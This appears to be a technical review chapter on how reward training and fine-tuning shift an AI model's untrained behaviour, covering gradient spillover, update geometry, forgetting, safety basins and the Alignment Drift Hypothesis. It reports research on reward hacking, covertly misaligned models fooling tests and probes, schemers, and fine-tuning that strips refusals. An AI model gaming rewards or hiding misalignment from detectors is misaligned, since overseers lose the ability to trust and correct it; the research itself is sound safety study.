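When Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded correct answers to questions marked A, their model stopped answering questions marked B, although that training included no B questions. A model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so a training step that raises reward on one prompt generally changes its answers to others too. The size and direction of each change depend on how the gradient for the other prompt aligns with the gradient for the rewarded one.

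### The inner product of two gradients

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward on the training prompts. Let $T(\theta)$ be how often the policy shows some trait in a situation that training never scores, such as refusing to help with a fraud. A gradient step adds $\alpha \nabla J$ to the weights. If the step is small, the trait changes by

$$T(\theta + \alpha \nabla J) - T(\theta) \approx \alpha\, \nabla T \cdot \nabla J.$$

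The trait becomes more common if the inner product of the two gradients is positive and rarer if it is negative. If it is zero, the trait doesn't change to first order.

For one training prompt $x$ and one unscored prompt $x'$, writing out both gradients gives

$$\nabla T \cdot \nabla J = \sum_{y'} \sum_{y} \pi(y' \mid x')\,(g(y') - \bar g)\;\pi(y \mid x)\,A(x,y)\;\big\langle \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x'),\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \big\rangle,$$

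where $g(y')$ is 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the rest, and $\bar g$ is its average. The last factor is the extent to which making $y$ more likely on one prompt also makes $y'$ more likely on the other. If each prompt had its own weights, this factor would be zero and there would be no spillover.

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ has log-odds $u \cdot \theta$ of solving a maths problem and $4.6 + v \cdot \theta$ of refusing a harmful request, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors. The weights start at zero, so the model initially solves the problem half the time and refuses the request 99% of the time. Training then moves the weights along $u$ until the model solves the problem 99% of the time.

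| $u \cdot v$ | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.6% |
| 0 | 99% |
| −0.2 | 97.5% |
| −0.8 | 71% |

The reward and the training curve are the same in every row. Spillover can also be an improvement, as in the top row.

Tasks share features such as grammar, tone and compliance with instructions, so their gradients aren't random, and training on one task can change behaviour on another. If unrelated tasks had random gradients, this spillover would be negligible, because the cosine of the angle between two random directions in a space with a billion dimensions is typically about 0.00003.

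The optimiser also affects spillover. With Adam, the usual choice, early steps are close to the sign of the gradient. Suppose $\nabla J = (1, 0.1)$ and $\nabla T = (0.1, -1)$, which are orthogonal. A plain gradient step leaves the trait unchanged to first order, but a sign step moves the weights along $(1, 1)$, whose inner product with $\nabla T$ is −0.9. Predicting spillover in a real run therefore requires the inner product of $\nabla T$ with the optimiser's actual step.

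### How curvature can bend the path

Gradients that start out orthogonal to the directions that matter for safety may not stay that way. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that curvature can bend the training path into those directions. Their argument concerns fine-tuning in general, which includes reward optimisation.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, can show the effect. Both start at zero, training raises $a + c\,ab$, and refusals depend only on $b$. The gradient at the start is $(1, 0)$, so the first step doesn't affect refusals. But as $a$ grows, the gradient's second component, $ca$, starts to move $b$. After a short training time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $ct^2/2$. If the harm is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda b^2$, where $\lambda$ is the sensitivity of refusals to $b$, it is about $\lambda c^2 t^4 / 8$, so training for twice as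 long does 16 times as much harm. If the gradient had pointed partly along $b$ from the start, the harm would have grown with $t^2$, which is faster at first.

For a general loss with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$, the path begins as

$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2} H g.$$

Springer and colleagues state three conditions for their fourth-power law. The trait must be sensitive to only a few directions, the gradient $g$ must start almost orthogonal to them, and $Hg$ must have a component of at least $\gamma$ along them, after weighting by sensitivity. They measure harm as the KL divergence from the aligned model on prompts that test the trait. Under the law, this harm grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^2 t^4$ early in training.

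The law applies only near the starting point, and it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The main version also assumes that the aligned model matches the ideal behaviour perfectly, though an appendix relaxes this assumption.

The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error of order $t^3$ from a term of order $t^4$, and when $t$ is small, $t^3$ is larger. The law can fail. In the two-weight model, suppose refusals depend on $b - ca^2/2$ instead of $b$ alone. Their sensitivity at the starting point is the same as before, so all three conditions still hold. But along the path, $b$ and $ca^2/2$ are both about $ct^2/2$, so the fourth-power harm cancels because the safe region bends with the path. A second version of the law, for sensitive directions that rotate during training, requires the bending to outweigh the rotation. That excludes this example, but the proof still has the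 $t^3$ error. Springer and colleagues have therefore not proved their claim that degradation is "structurally inevitable" under their conditions.

Springer and colleagues' experiments test only part of the theory. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two small open models on seven datasets, then had another model rate the harmfulness of the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B on 100 school maths problems raised its score from 1.11 to 1.38, while 100 examples of bad medical advice raised it to 3.65. To predict the damage, they multiplied each weight change by the sensitivity of safe answers to it. In full fine-tuning, this overlap score was higher for most of the damaging datasets than for the benign ones. It showed no clear relation to harm under LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.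 They did not compute $\gamma$, because second derivatives take too much computation at this scale, so the bending itself remains untested.

Not all measurements fit the description of alignment as a sharp ridge. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that alignment training reduced the sharpness of the loss on refusals roughly 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then raised the sharpness in the last layer 11-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. These figures may partly reflect how likely the model is to refuse, because the measure uses the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which shrinks as refusals become more certain. In a simple two-way choice, raising the refusal rate from 90% to 99% is enough to lower such a measure 100-fold.

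Guo and colleagues also selected benign examples by how strongly their gradients conflicted with safety. Training on high-conflict, low-conflict or random examples damaged refusals about equally. Springer and colleagues got a different result with Llama. Its harmfulness score rose to 3.70 after training on 100 instruction examples that earlier researchers had selected by gradient, but only to 1.76 after training on 100 random ones. Gradients at the start of training therefore appear to predict the outcome of a whole run in some set-ups but not others.

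### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it may not apply to reinforcement learning if the two methods change the weights differently. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of the weights. If most weights really stayed fixed, there might be less room for training to affect other behaviour.

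Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% look unchanged after rounding. An update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change the rounded value. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. A typical step in their runs is about 0.000003, so the weight needs about 13 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small updates accumulate.

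Two other results support this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision and got identical performance with no sparsity. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examines five kinds of reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model and traces the sparsity to the conversion to bfloat16.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree that the unchanged weights are a surface artefact but argue that they reveal a real bias in where updates land. With a test designed for bfloat16, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one middle layer, about 58% of the weights changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both,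 compared with about 43% expected by chance.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the updates avoid the "principal weights", which they find by approximating each weight matrix by its strongest directions and taking the largest entries of the approximation. Earlier researchers had found that altering these weights sharply damages reasoning, so Zhu and colleagues use them as a stand-in for high curvature, which takes too much compute to measure directly. They theorise that each step of reinforcement learning makes only a small change in KL divergence, and that the structure of the pretrained model steers this change towards low-curvature directions. They found the same pattern in agents and in models trained on preferences.

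Rounding alone could explain part of this pattern. Principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides more updates to large weights than to small ones. The same small weights would also cross the rounding threshold in run after run. To test whether the model's structure causes the bias, Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered the weights of two layers without changing the function the network computes. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. But this also changes which entries are small, so the test doesn't separate their explanation from rounding.

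Their training experiments give more direct evidence. When only the principal half of the weights was trained, KL divergence changed most slowly and performance was markedly worse. Training about 70% of the weights, chosen to favour small and non-principal ones, closely matched ordinary training. Rounding may contribute here too, but it can't easily explain why a LoRA variant aimed at principal directions often collapsed at high learning rates when standard LoRA did not.

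None of this shows that reinforcement learning avoids the weights that matter for honesty or refusals. The principal weights are important to the pretrained matrix as a whole, but a weight that matters little to the matrix can still affect whether the model refuses a particular request.

### One dominant direction

The changes can also be concentrated in a few directions even when they touch every weight. Write $\Delta W$ for the total change in one weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits it into simple pieces:

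$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$$

Each piece responds to one pattern $v_i$ in the layer's input and adds one pattern $u_i$ to its output. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took models trained with reinforcement learning, kept only the largest piece of each matrix's update, and scaled it up to the size of the whole update. On reasoning tests, the resulting models were on average 99.17% as accurate as the fully trained ones. This is a ratio of accuracies, so if training had raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a model at 99% of the final accuracy would have kept about 96% of the gain. Supervised fine-tuning needed many more pieces.

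Cai and colleagues also found that the top direction changes along a nearly straight line during training, with an average $R^2$ (the share of variation that the fit accounts for) of 0.91. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarly linear changes in the weights and in the log-probabilities of individual tokens, most of which have an $R^2$ above 0.7. Such straight paths seem to leave less room for the bending that Springer and colleagues describe, but a slight bend is still possible and can matter if the trait is very sensitive to it.

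An update can have one dominant direction and still have nearly full rank, as Mukherjee and colleagues found, because rank counts every direction with a non-zero change, however weak. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows how much such counts depend on the cut-off. When directions below 1% of the largest singular value were excluded, 97% of the directions in one supervised update remained, compared with 99.6% for pure noise. With a 10% cut-off, the figures were 79% and 96%. The concentration isn't universal, since *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds low-rank updates in only one type of module in robot-control models.

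The top direction also affects behaviour other than reasoning. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, made the same reduction and measured safety, general knowledge and instruction-following. Scores on a safety benchmark fell by about 4 points in all four models trained only on verifiable rewards. The score of a fifth model, whose training had included supervised stages, rose from 45 to 66.

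Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller pieces preserve these other abilities, but the loss seems to come from the top direction itself, pushed much harder than in training, with the smaller pieces offsetting some of it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point for one of the four, has no update and so also lacks the smaller pieces, yet it scored 78.3. The fully trained version scored 77.4, and the version with only the enlarged top direction scored 73.2. In the spillover formula, the direction that carries the reasoning gain would have a negative inner product with the safety score.

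### Change in outputs and change in weights as predictors of forgetting

The total distance a model moves in parameter space would be a useful warning sign if it determined how much other behaviour changed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested whether it does in *RL's Razor* (2025) by measuring forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model learns a new task.

In the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement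 learning left these earlier skills almost unchanged as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial forgetting, most of all in maths.

Language models are too expensive to train to convergence hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small substitute. They trained a three-layer network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies were equally correct. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. They fitted a quadratic curve from each candidate measure to forgetting:

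| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting policy to new policy | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new policy to starting policy | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Straight-line distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights, straight-line distance weighted by sensitivity | 0.58 |
| Weights, largest singular value of the change | 0.58 |
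| Hidden activations | 0.52–0.55 |

The output distances were measured only on the new task, not on the old clothing task. Some networks' weights changed a lot without forgetting, while other networks forgot after small weight changes. Even weighting each change by its effect on the old task's outputs raised the $R^2$ only to 0.58. The best predictor of forgetting averages over the starting policy's outputs, so it penalises the new policy for no longer producing them. The usual KL penalty in RLHF averages over the new policy's outputs instead, but it predicted forgetting almost as well.

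Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the explanation by using supervised fine-tuning with correct labels chosen to keep the network as close as possible to its starting policy in KL divergence. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So the advantage of reinforcement learning in this task came from the policy it reached, and another method could do better by aiming for a policy closer to the starting one.

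The relationship is weaker in language models, where the same kind of curve had an $R^2$ of 0.71. In *Retaining by Doing*, an independent study of models with up to 8 billion parameters, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to training on the model's own outputs, and found that removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six data points per setting.

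Mathematically, the divergence on a new task does not have to predict forgetting on an old one. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that uses the divergence on the old task's prompts. If the old task's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and its answers are 100 tokens long, an average divergence of 0.0002 nats per token means that the average reward can change by at most 0.1. A small divergence on the new task does not limit the change in this way unless the two sets of prompts are similar. The chatbot that helped with fraud on one prompt in a thousand had this problem.

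Given these results, a large move in parameter space is not enough to show that a model has lost its values. To first order, a trait changes by $\nabla T \cdot \Delta\theta$, which is the length of the weight change times the length of the trait's gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. For a given gradient, the length of the weight change sets only an upper limit on how much the trait changes. Distance is still somewhat informative, since Cai and colleagues found supervised updates to be 10 to 100 times as large as those from reinforcement learning, and supervised training causes more forgetting. But within one task, distance is a poor predictor. KL divergence is a better predictor of lost skills, but that doesn't establish that it predicts changes in honesty or motives, because a model can become more flattering and stay just as good at coding.

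### Directional change in runs that hack their reward

The direction of the weight change might be more informative than its length. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, with a loophole planted in the prompts that let the model earn a high proxy reward without solving the problems. They measured the true reward by evaluating the model with the loophole removed.

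Deng and colleagues extracted the top output direction $u_1$ of each matrix's update after 20 steps and after 80, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two. In a run without hacking, the similarity averaged around 0.8 for almost every type of matrix. In a run that learned to hack, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. Two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0, so on average even the hacking run kept much of its early direction.

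Deng and colleagues then tried to keep training within directions they trusted. They first ran a few steps of supervised training on clean data and took the top $K$ output directions of the resulting weight change, as the columns of a matrix $U$. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each gradient $G$ with

$$G^{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^\top G.$$

This discards every part of the update whose effect on the layer's output lies outside the trusted directions. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ weights the remaining directions by how strongly each appeared in the clean run. The comparison included two existing methods, a penalty on large gradients and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours flat regions of the loss.

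| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, $K = 1$ | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Projection, $K = 5$ | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Projection, $K = 10$ | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Under ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, and the true reward later collapsed. With $K = 1$, the proxy reward did not reach that level within 400 steps. With $K = 5$ or 10, the model showed no hacking for the first 200 steps.

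The projection experiment intervened directly on the updates and had a large effect. It shows that restricting the direction of updates can delay this particular hack, but not why. Projection removes most of the model's freedom to learn anything new, including the loophole, so it might delay the hack whichever directions are kept. Projecting onto the same number of random directions would show whether the clean directions matter, but Deng and colleagues report no such comparison. The supervised warm-up may also account for some of the true reward that the projected runs preserved.

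The evidence for drift itself is correlational. The model began using the loophole between the two checkpoints, and a change of direction is expected when a model moves from learning one skill to another. A run that switched from algebra to geometry, with no loophole to exploit, might change direction as much. The similarity measure also compares a run with its own earlier steps, which are a trustworthy standard only if they were improving the right behaviour.

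Deng and colleagues describe their workshop paper as preliminary. They tested one model, with 3 billion parameters, and planted the loophole themselves. Training on clean data also requires developers to know which data is clean, which is easier for maths answers than for honesty. They measured only performance on maths problems, so the results don't show whether the model's other behaviour changed during the hacking run, though researchers have found broader misconduct in some models that learned to hack.

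## How large the aligned region is and how easily it is left

Whether training takes a model out of the aligned region depends on the region's shape as well as the direction of the training steps. If aligned weight settings are rare and surrounded by misaligned ones, even undirected changes should eventually take the model out of the region. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, develop this idea into their Alignment Drift Hypothesis.

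### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

They compare an aligned model to a warm pot in a cold room. Concentrated heat is a very specific arrangement, and random molecular motion spreads it out. An aligned model is also a specific arrangement of weights and memories, so random changes should tend to make it less aligned. A burner keeps the pot warm until the gas runs out. Developers can likewise keep selecting models that pass alignment tests, but any fixed set of tests has flaws, and enough selection will produce models that exploit them, just as a policy eventually learns to exploit a fixed reward model.

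Clymer and colleagues then raise a serious objection to their own argument. Developers correct the misalignment they can see, so a model can only drift into misalignment that stays hidden. But a covertly misaligned model has to perform well, behave well under testing and perhaps fool lie detectors, which is also a very specific arrangement. It is therefore unclear why models would drift from alignment to covert misalignment and not the other way.

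The hypothesis needs some asymmetry between the two, which they set out as three claims about parameter space:

1. Covertly misaligned settings fill far more of the space than aligned settings that do about as well in training.
2. Paths of low loss connect the two kinds of region, so gradients don't block the way.
3. After enough training steps, a model is more likely to be in the larger region, wherever it started.

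As far as they knew, nobody had tested any of these claims.

### Counting goals, functions and weights

The usual argument that the aligned region is small is the counting argument, which Carlsmith (2023) sets out in *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to do this, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, so in that sense there are more possible schemers. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously. He puts less weight on the "strict" version, which concludes directly from the count that training probably selects a schemer.

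Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. Suppose a network learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit every example, and hardly any of them get even half of the remaining problems right. By counting, the network should fail on new problems, but networks trained this way do generalise. Belrose and Pope reject the looser argument for the same reason, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

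The parody rebuts arguments that count functions, but it doesn't settle how large the regions are. Several readers replied that one should count weight settings instead, and that many more settings produce a given simple function than a given complicated one. That count correctly predicts that networks learn addition. Its prediction about scheming is much less clear, because an arbitrary goal may take less to specify than helpfulness does, but deception takes computation that honesty doesn't need.

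*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to argue that the share of goals that are friendly depends on how one describes the space of goals. In the paradox, the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. One reader objected that the share of friendly goals is tiny under almost any natural description. The reply was that very few of the possible animals cleverer than a mouse have legs, yet evolution readily produces legs, so the selection process matters more than the count.

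A natural measure of a region's volume in parameter space is the probability that a network's randomly drawn initial weights fall inside it. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network, move in random directions until its outputs have changed by 0.01 nats of KL divergence, and combine the distances into an estimate of volume. For Pythia 31M, a tiny language model, they estimate that the chance of randomly drawing weights in this region is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

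A model with a billion weights has a parameter space with a billion dimensions, where shrinking a region's width by 1% in every dimension reduces its volume by a factor of more than $10^{4{,}300{,}000}$. One region could therefore have a vastly larger volume than another without being noticeably wider.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to fit its training images but do badly on others. The poisoned network had the smaller volume. A covertly misaligned model also does well in training and badly elsewhere, so this result is mild evidence against the claim that such models fill more of the space. The evidence is mild because the experiment measured the surroundings of one network of each kind, while the claim concerns the total volume of all covertly misaligned settings. Misclassifying images is also rather different from pursuing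 a hidden goal.

### Paths between regions, and the length of training

There is even less evidence about low-loss paths. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who found poisoned networks close in parameter space to the good networks that ordinary training finds. The poisoned networks did no better than chance on new data, while the good one scored 98.5%. So bad solutions can be nearby, but the experiment doesn't show that a low-loss path leads to them, and ordinary training didn't find them.

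Clymer and colleagues suggest a reason there might be no such path. Suppose developers use a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activations, to check for lying. A step that makes the model better at fooling the probe might also distort representations the model needs for writing code. The loss would then rise along the way, forming a ridge between the two regions.

The claim that long training ends in the larger region resembles the "volume hypothesis", the idea that networks generalise well because good solutions fill more of parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of this hypothesis, in which training draws weight settings exactly in proportion to their prior probability and fit, is likely false for real networks. They endorse a weaker form that compares whole basins.

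Even if the claim is true, it might not matter in a training run of ordinary length. Suppose each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of moving an aligned model into the covert region and a 1 in a million chance of moving it back. Over enough steps, the model would be in the covert region about 99% of the time, but after 1,000 steps the chance that it is there is still below 10%. The starting point may also matter more as training goes on, since policy-gradient steps can amplify whichever of two equally rewarded patterns was more common at the start.

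### Two toy models and a verdict

Clymer and colleagues built two toy models to see how fast drift might be. One simulates 10,000 AI agents, all initially aligned. Each has a fixed chance per step of becoming misaligned, and is either detectable or undetectable if it does. Developers replace the misaligned agents they detect with aligned ones, whose attributes they copy from the current population, but the undetectable misaligned agents remain.

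Alignment fell surprisingly slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The agents that drifted fastest mostly disappeared early, so after 100 steps most of those left were agents that took more than 100 steps to drift. Alignment therefore fell about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. But this depended on the starting population. When it had fewer slow-drifting agents, much more misalignment accumulated before the drift slowed.

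The other toy model applies gradient descent to four numbers: capability, alignment, and the bias and noise of a misalignment detector. Training rewards capability and the detector's reading, and small random changes occasionally lower alignment.

Suppose there is no noise and the detector's reading is alignment plus bias, capped at 1. Alignment starts at 1 and bias at 0. If nudges lower alignment by 0.1, the reading drops to 0.9. The gradient then raises alignment and bias equally until the reading is back at 1, which leaves alignment at 0.95 and bias at 0.05. Each correction restores only half of the lost alignment, so once the nudges add up to 1, alignment is down to 0.5 and the detector still reads 1.

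Noise makes the problem worse, because false alarms increase the bias even when the model is perfectly aligned. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for biasing the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how large that penalty is for a real model, which we can't learn from a toy model.

They think the hypothesis is probably false of current agents because of how real models have behaved. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained without any reward for honesty or harmlessness, produced mostly benign reasoning. Most of the misalignment they had seen looked like characters from the pretraining text or behaviour that a reward had reinforced, rather than goals that a model had reached by chance.

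They also ran a small supervised test, fine-tuning two models on neutral instruction-following data and then giving them scenarios in which breaking the law would help them preserve themselves. Llama-3-70B-Instruct barely changed, while misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell. The hypothesis predicts neither result. They add that even if the hypothesis is true, drift might be too slow to be a problem.

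### Random changes to the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured the region around ordinary aligned models more directly by adding random changes to the weights of four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scaled each change to the size of the layer's own weights, up to half that size in either direction, and counted how many of 80 harmful requests each altered model failed to refuse.

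Peng and colleagues found that refusals hardly changed over a fairly wide range of perturbations to the model's weights, then collapsed in almost a single step. They call the flat part a "safety basin", and found a wider one in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in the 7-billion version. *AsFT* (2025) formally defined a basin as the set of bounded perturbations, along two random directions, that keep the failure rate below a threshold. A basin defined this way covers only a thin slice of the aligned region and reflects a single standard of conduct.

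When Peng and colleagues changed Llama 2's weights in one direction by a quarter of their size, the model wrote a fluent guide to creating computer viruses. When they made the opposite change, it still refused. Changes half the size of the weights produced gibberish in both directions. They detected refusals by keyword, so gibberish counted as a failure to refuse. Some of the apparent loss of safety at the extremes is therefore a loss of the ability to write coherently.

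*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports basins for general knowledge, maths and coding. Peng and colleagues had thought that only safety had a basin, because scores on knowledge tests declined gradually. The basins Chen and colleagues found were larger in bigger models and in models pretrained for longer. They appeared when generated answers were scored as right or wrong, whereas scores based on probabilities changed smoothly. The flat floor is therefore partly a product of the scoring, since the probability of a refusal can fall while the model still refuses. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring is not the whole explanation, because inside a basin the wording of answers often changed while the final answer stayed correct.

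### Why fine-tuning leaves the basin so quickly

A wide basin seems hard to reconcile with how easily fine-tuning removes refusals. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on ten harmful examples, and its failure rate on 520 harmful requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the rate to 95.4%, but it stayed at 0.2% when they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones.

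The aligned region can extend very far in almost every direction and still have an edge very close by, mostly for geometric reasons. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random step of length $R$ moves only about $R/\sqrt{d}$ along any particular direction. With 7 billion weights, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 84,000. If refusals depend on one direction, a step along it damages them as much as a random step about 84,000 times as long.

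Chen and colleagues found that every ability collapsed after a very short distance along the worst direction they could find. Fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data had much the same effect as a random change, while fine-tuning on an ordinary instruction dataset left a narrower basin. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful data destroyed refusals but left maths, coding and general knowledge intact.

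They also prove a bound that covers any fine-tuning at all. Add random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, and let $p$ be the model's average safety score. After fine-tuning moves the weights by a straight-line distance $D$, the average score with noise is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - D/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. For Qwen2.5-7B they establish $p \ge 0.9$ at $\sigma = 0.003$. The bound then guarantees a score above one half only if $D$ is less than about 0.0038.

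This allowance is tiny. If each of 7 billion weights moves by 0.000003, the typical size of a reinforcement-learning step in the runs that Miahi and Belilovsky studied, $D$ is 0.25 after a single step, about 65 times the allowance. The theorem is correct, and larger basins do give stronger guarantees, but at this basin size we can learn almost nothing from it about real fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals are to different directions in each block of weights, before any extra safety training. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity, compared with 27% for science questions. In one late layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. A rougher count showed a modest difference, with 8 important directions for refusals and 11 for science. Refusals also tend to be worded alike, which alone would make their gradients point in similar directions.

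In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 6% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on 100 harmless instruction examples and 75% afterwards. In a version with extra safety training, compliance rose from 0% to 86%.

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as limited, but the second model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 66% to 52%, which suggests rather aggressive training. With LoRA, the first model's compliance rate was only 2% after 100 examples and 45% after 5,000. Springer and colleagues saw only slight harm from 100 maths problems, so the quick collapse depends on the data and the settings as well as the model.

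All the fine-tuning described so far was supervised, including the safety training that Guo and colleagues added. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) come closer to reward optimisation in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, where they used reinforcement learning to train models to behave safely. They then fine-tuned these models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on school maths with a range of settings. The safety reward fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained policy grew, but it fell less in larger models.

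Most of their runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token, which can be far enough to remove refusals. A policy that refuses 99% of the time can stop refusing altogether by moving only 4.6 nats over the whole reply, provided that it keeps its usual wording when it complies. That is 0.046 nats per token for a reply of 100 tokens.

### Broad and narrow misalignment

Some fine-tuning does more than weaken refusals. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, also gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and others reported that this general misbehaviour can be easier to learn, and more stable, than misbehaviour confined to the training topic. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes later work by Soligo and colleagues as arguing that broad misalignment is easier to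 induce than the task-specific kind.

This gives some support to the claim about size. Among parameter settings that make a model give bad medical advice, the broadly misaligned ones may be easier to reach than the narrowly misaligned ones. But this comparison doesn't show that misaligned settings outnumber aligned ones among models that fit ordinary training data. The broadly misaligned models also misbehave openly, and developers can correct that kind of misalignment.

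Li and colleagues doubt that the misbehaviour is very general. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully and measured how far the original model's internal representation of each prompt lay from the average for the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were further away. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each model, both of which make the correlation look stronger.

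Li and colleagues found that changing the format of the training data between advice and code, while keeping the content, cut misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. They also compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned answers from others. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. If these measurements are right, different kinds of bad training do not all lead to one large misaligned region.

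Their experiments were supervised too, though researchers have also reported broad misalignment after reinforcement learning in which models hacked their rewards.

### Bringing a model back

OpenAI could undo its sycophantic update by restoring the old weights. Developers have to train the model further if they have no good copy or want to keep what it has learned since. This works well for restoring refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring compliance with harmful requests back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, they needed 50. The repair mostly preserved general abilities, though one model's score on one reading test fell by about 11 points.

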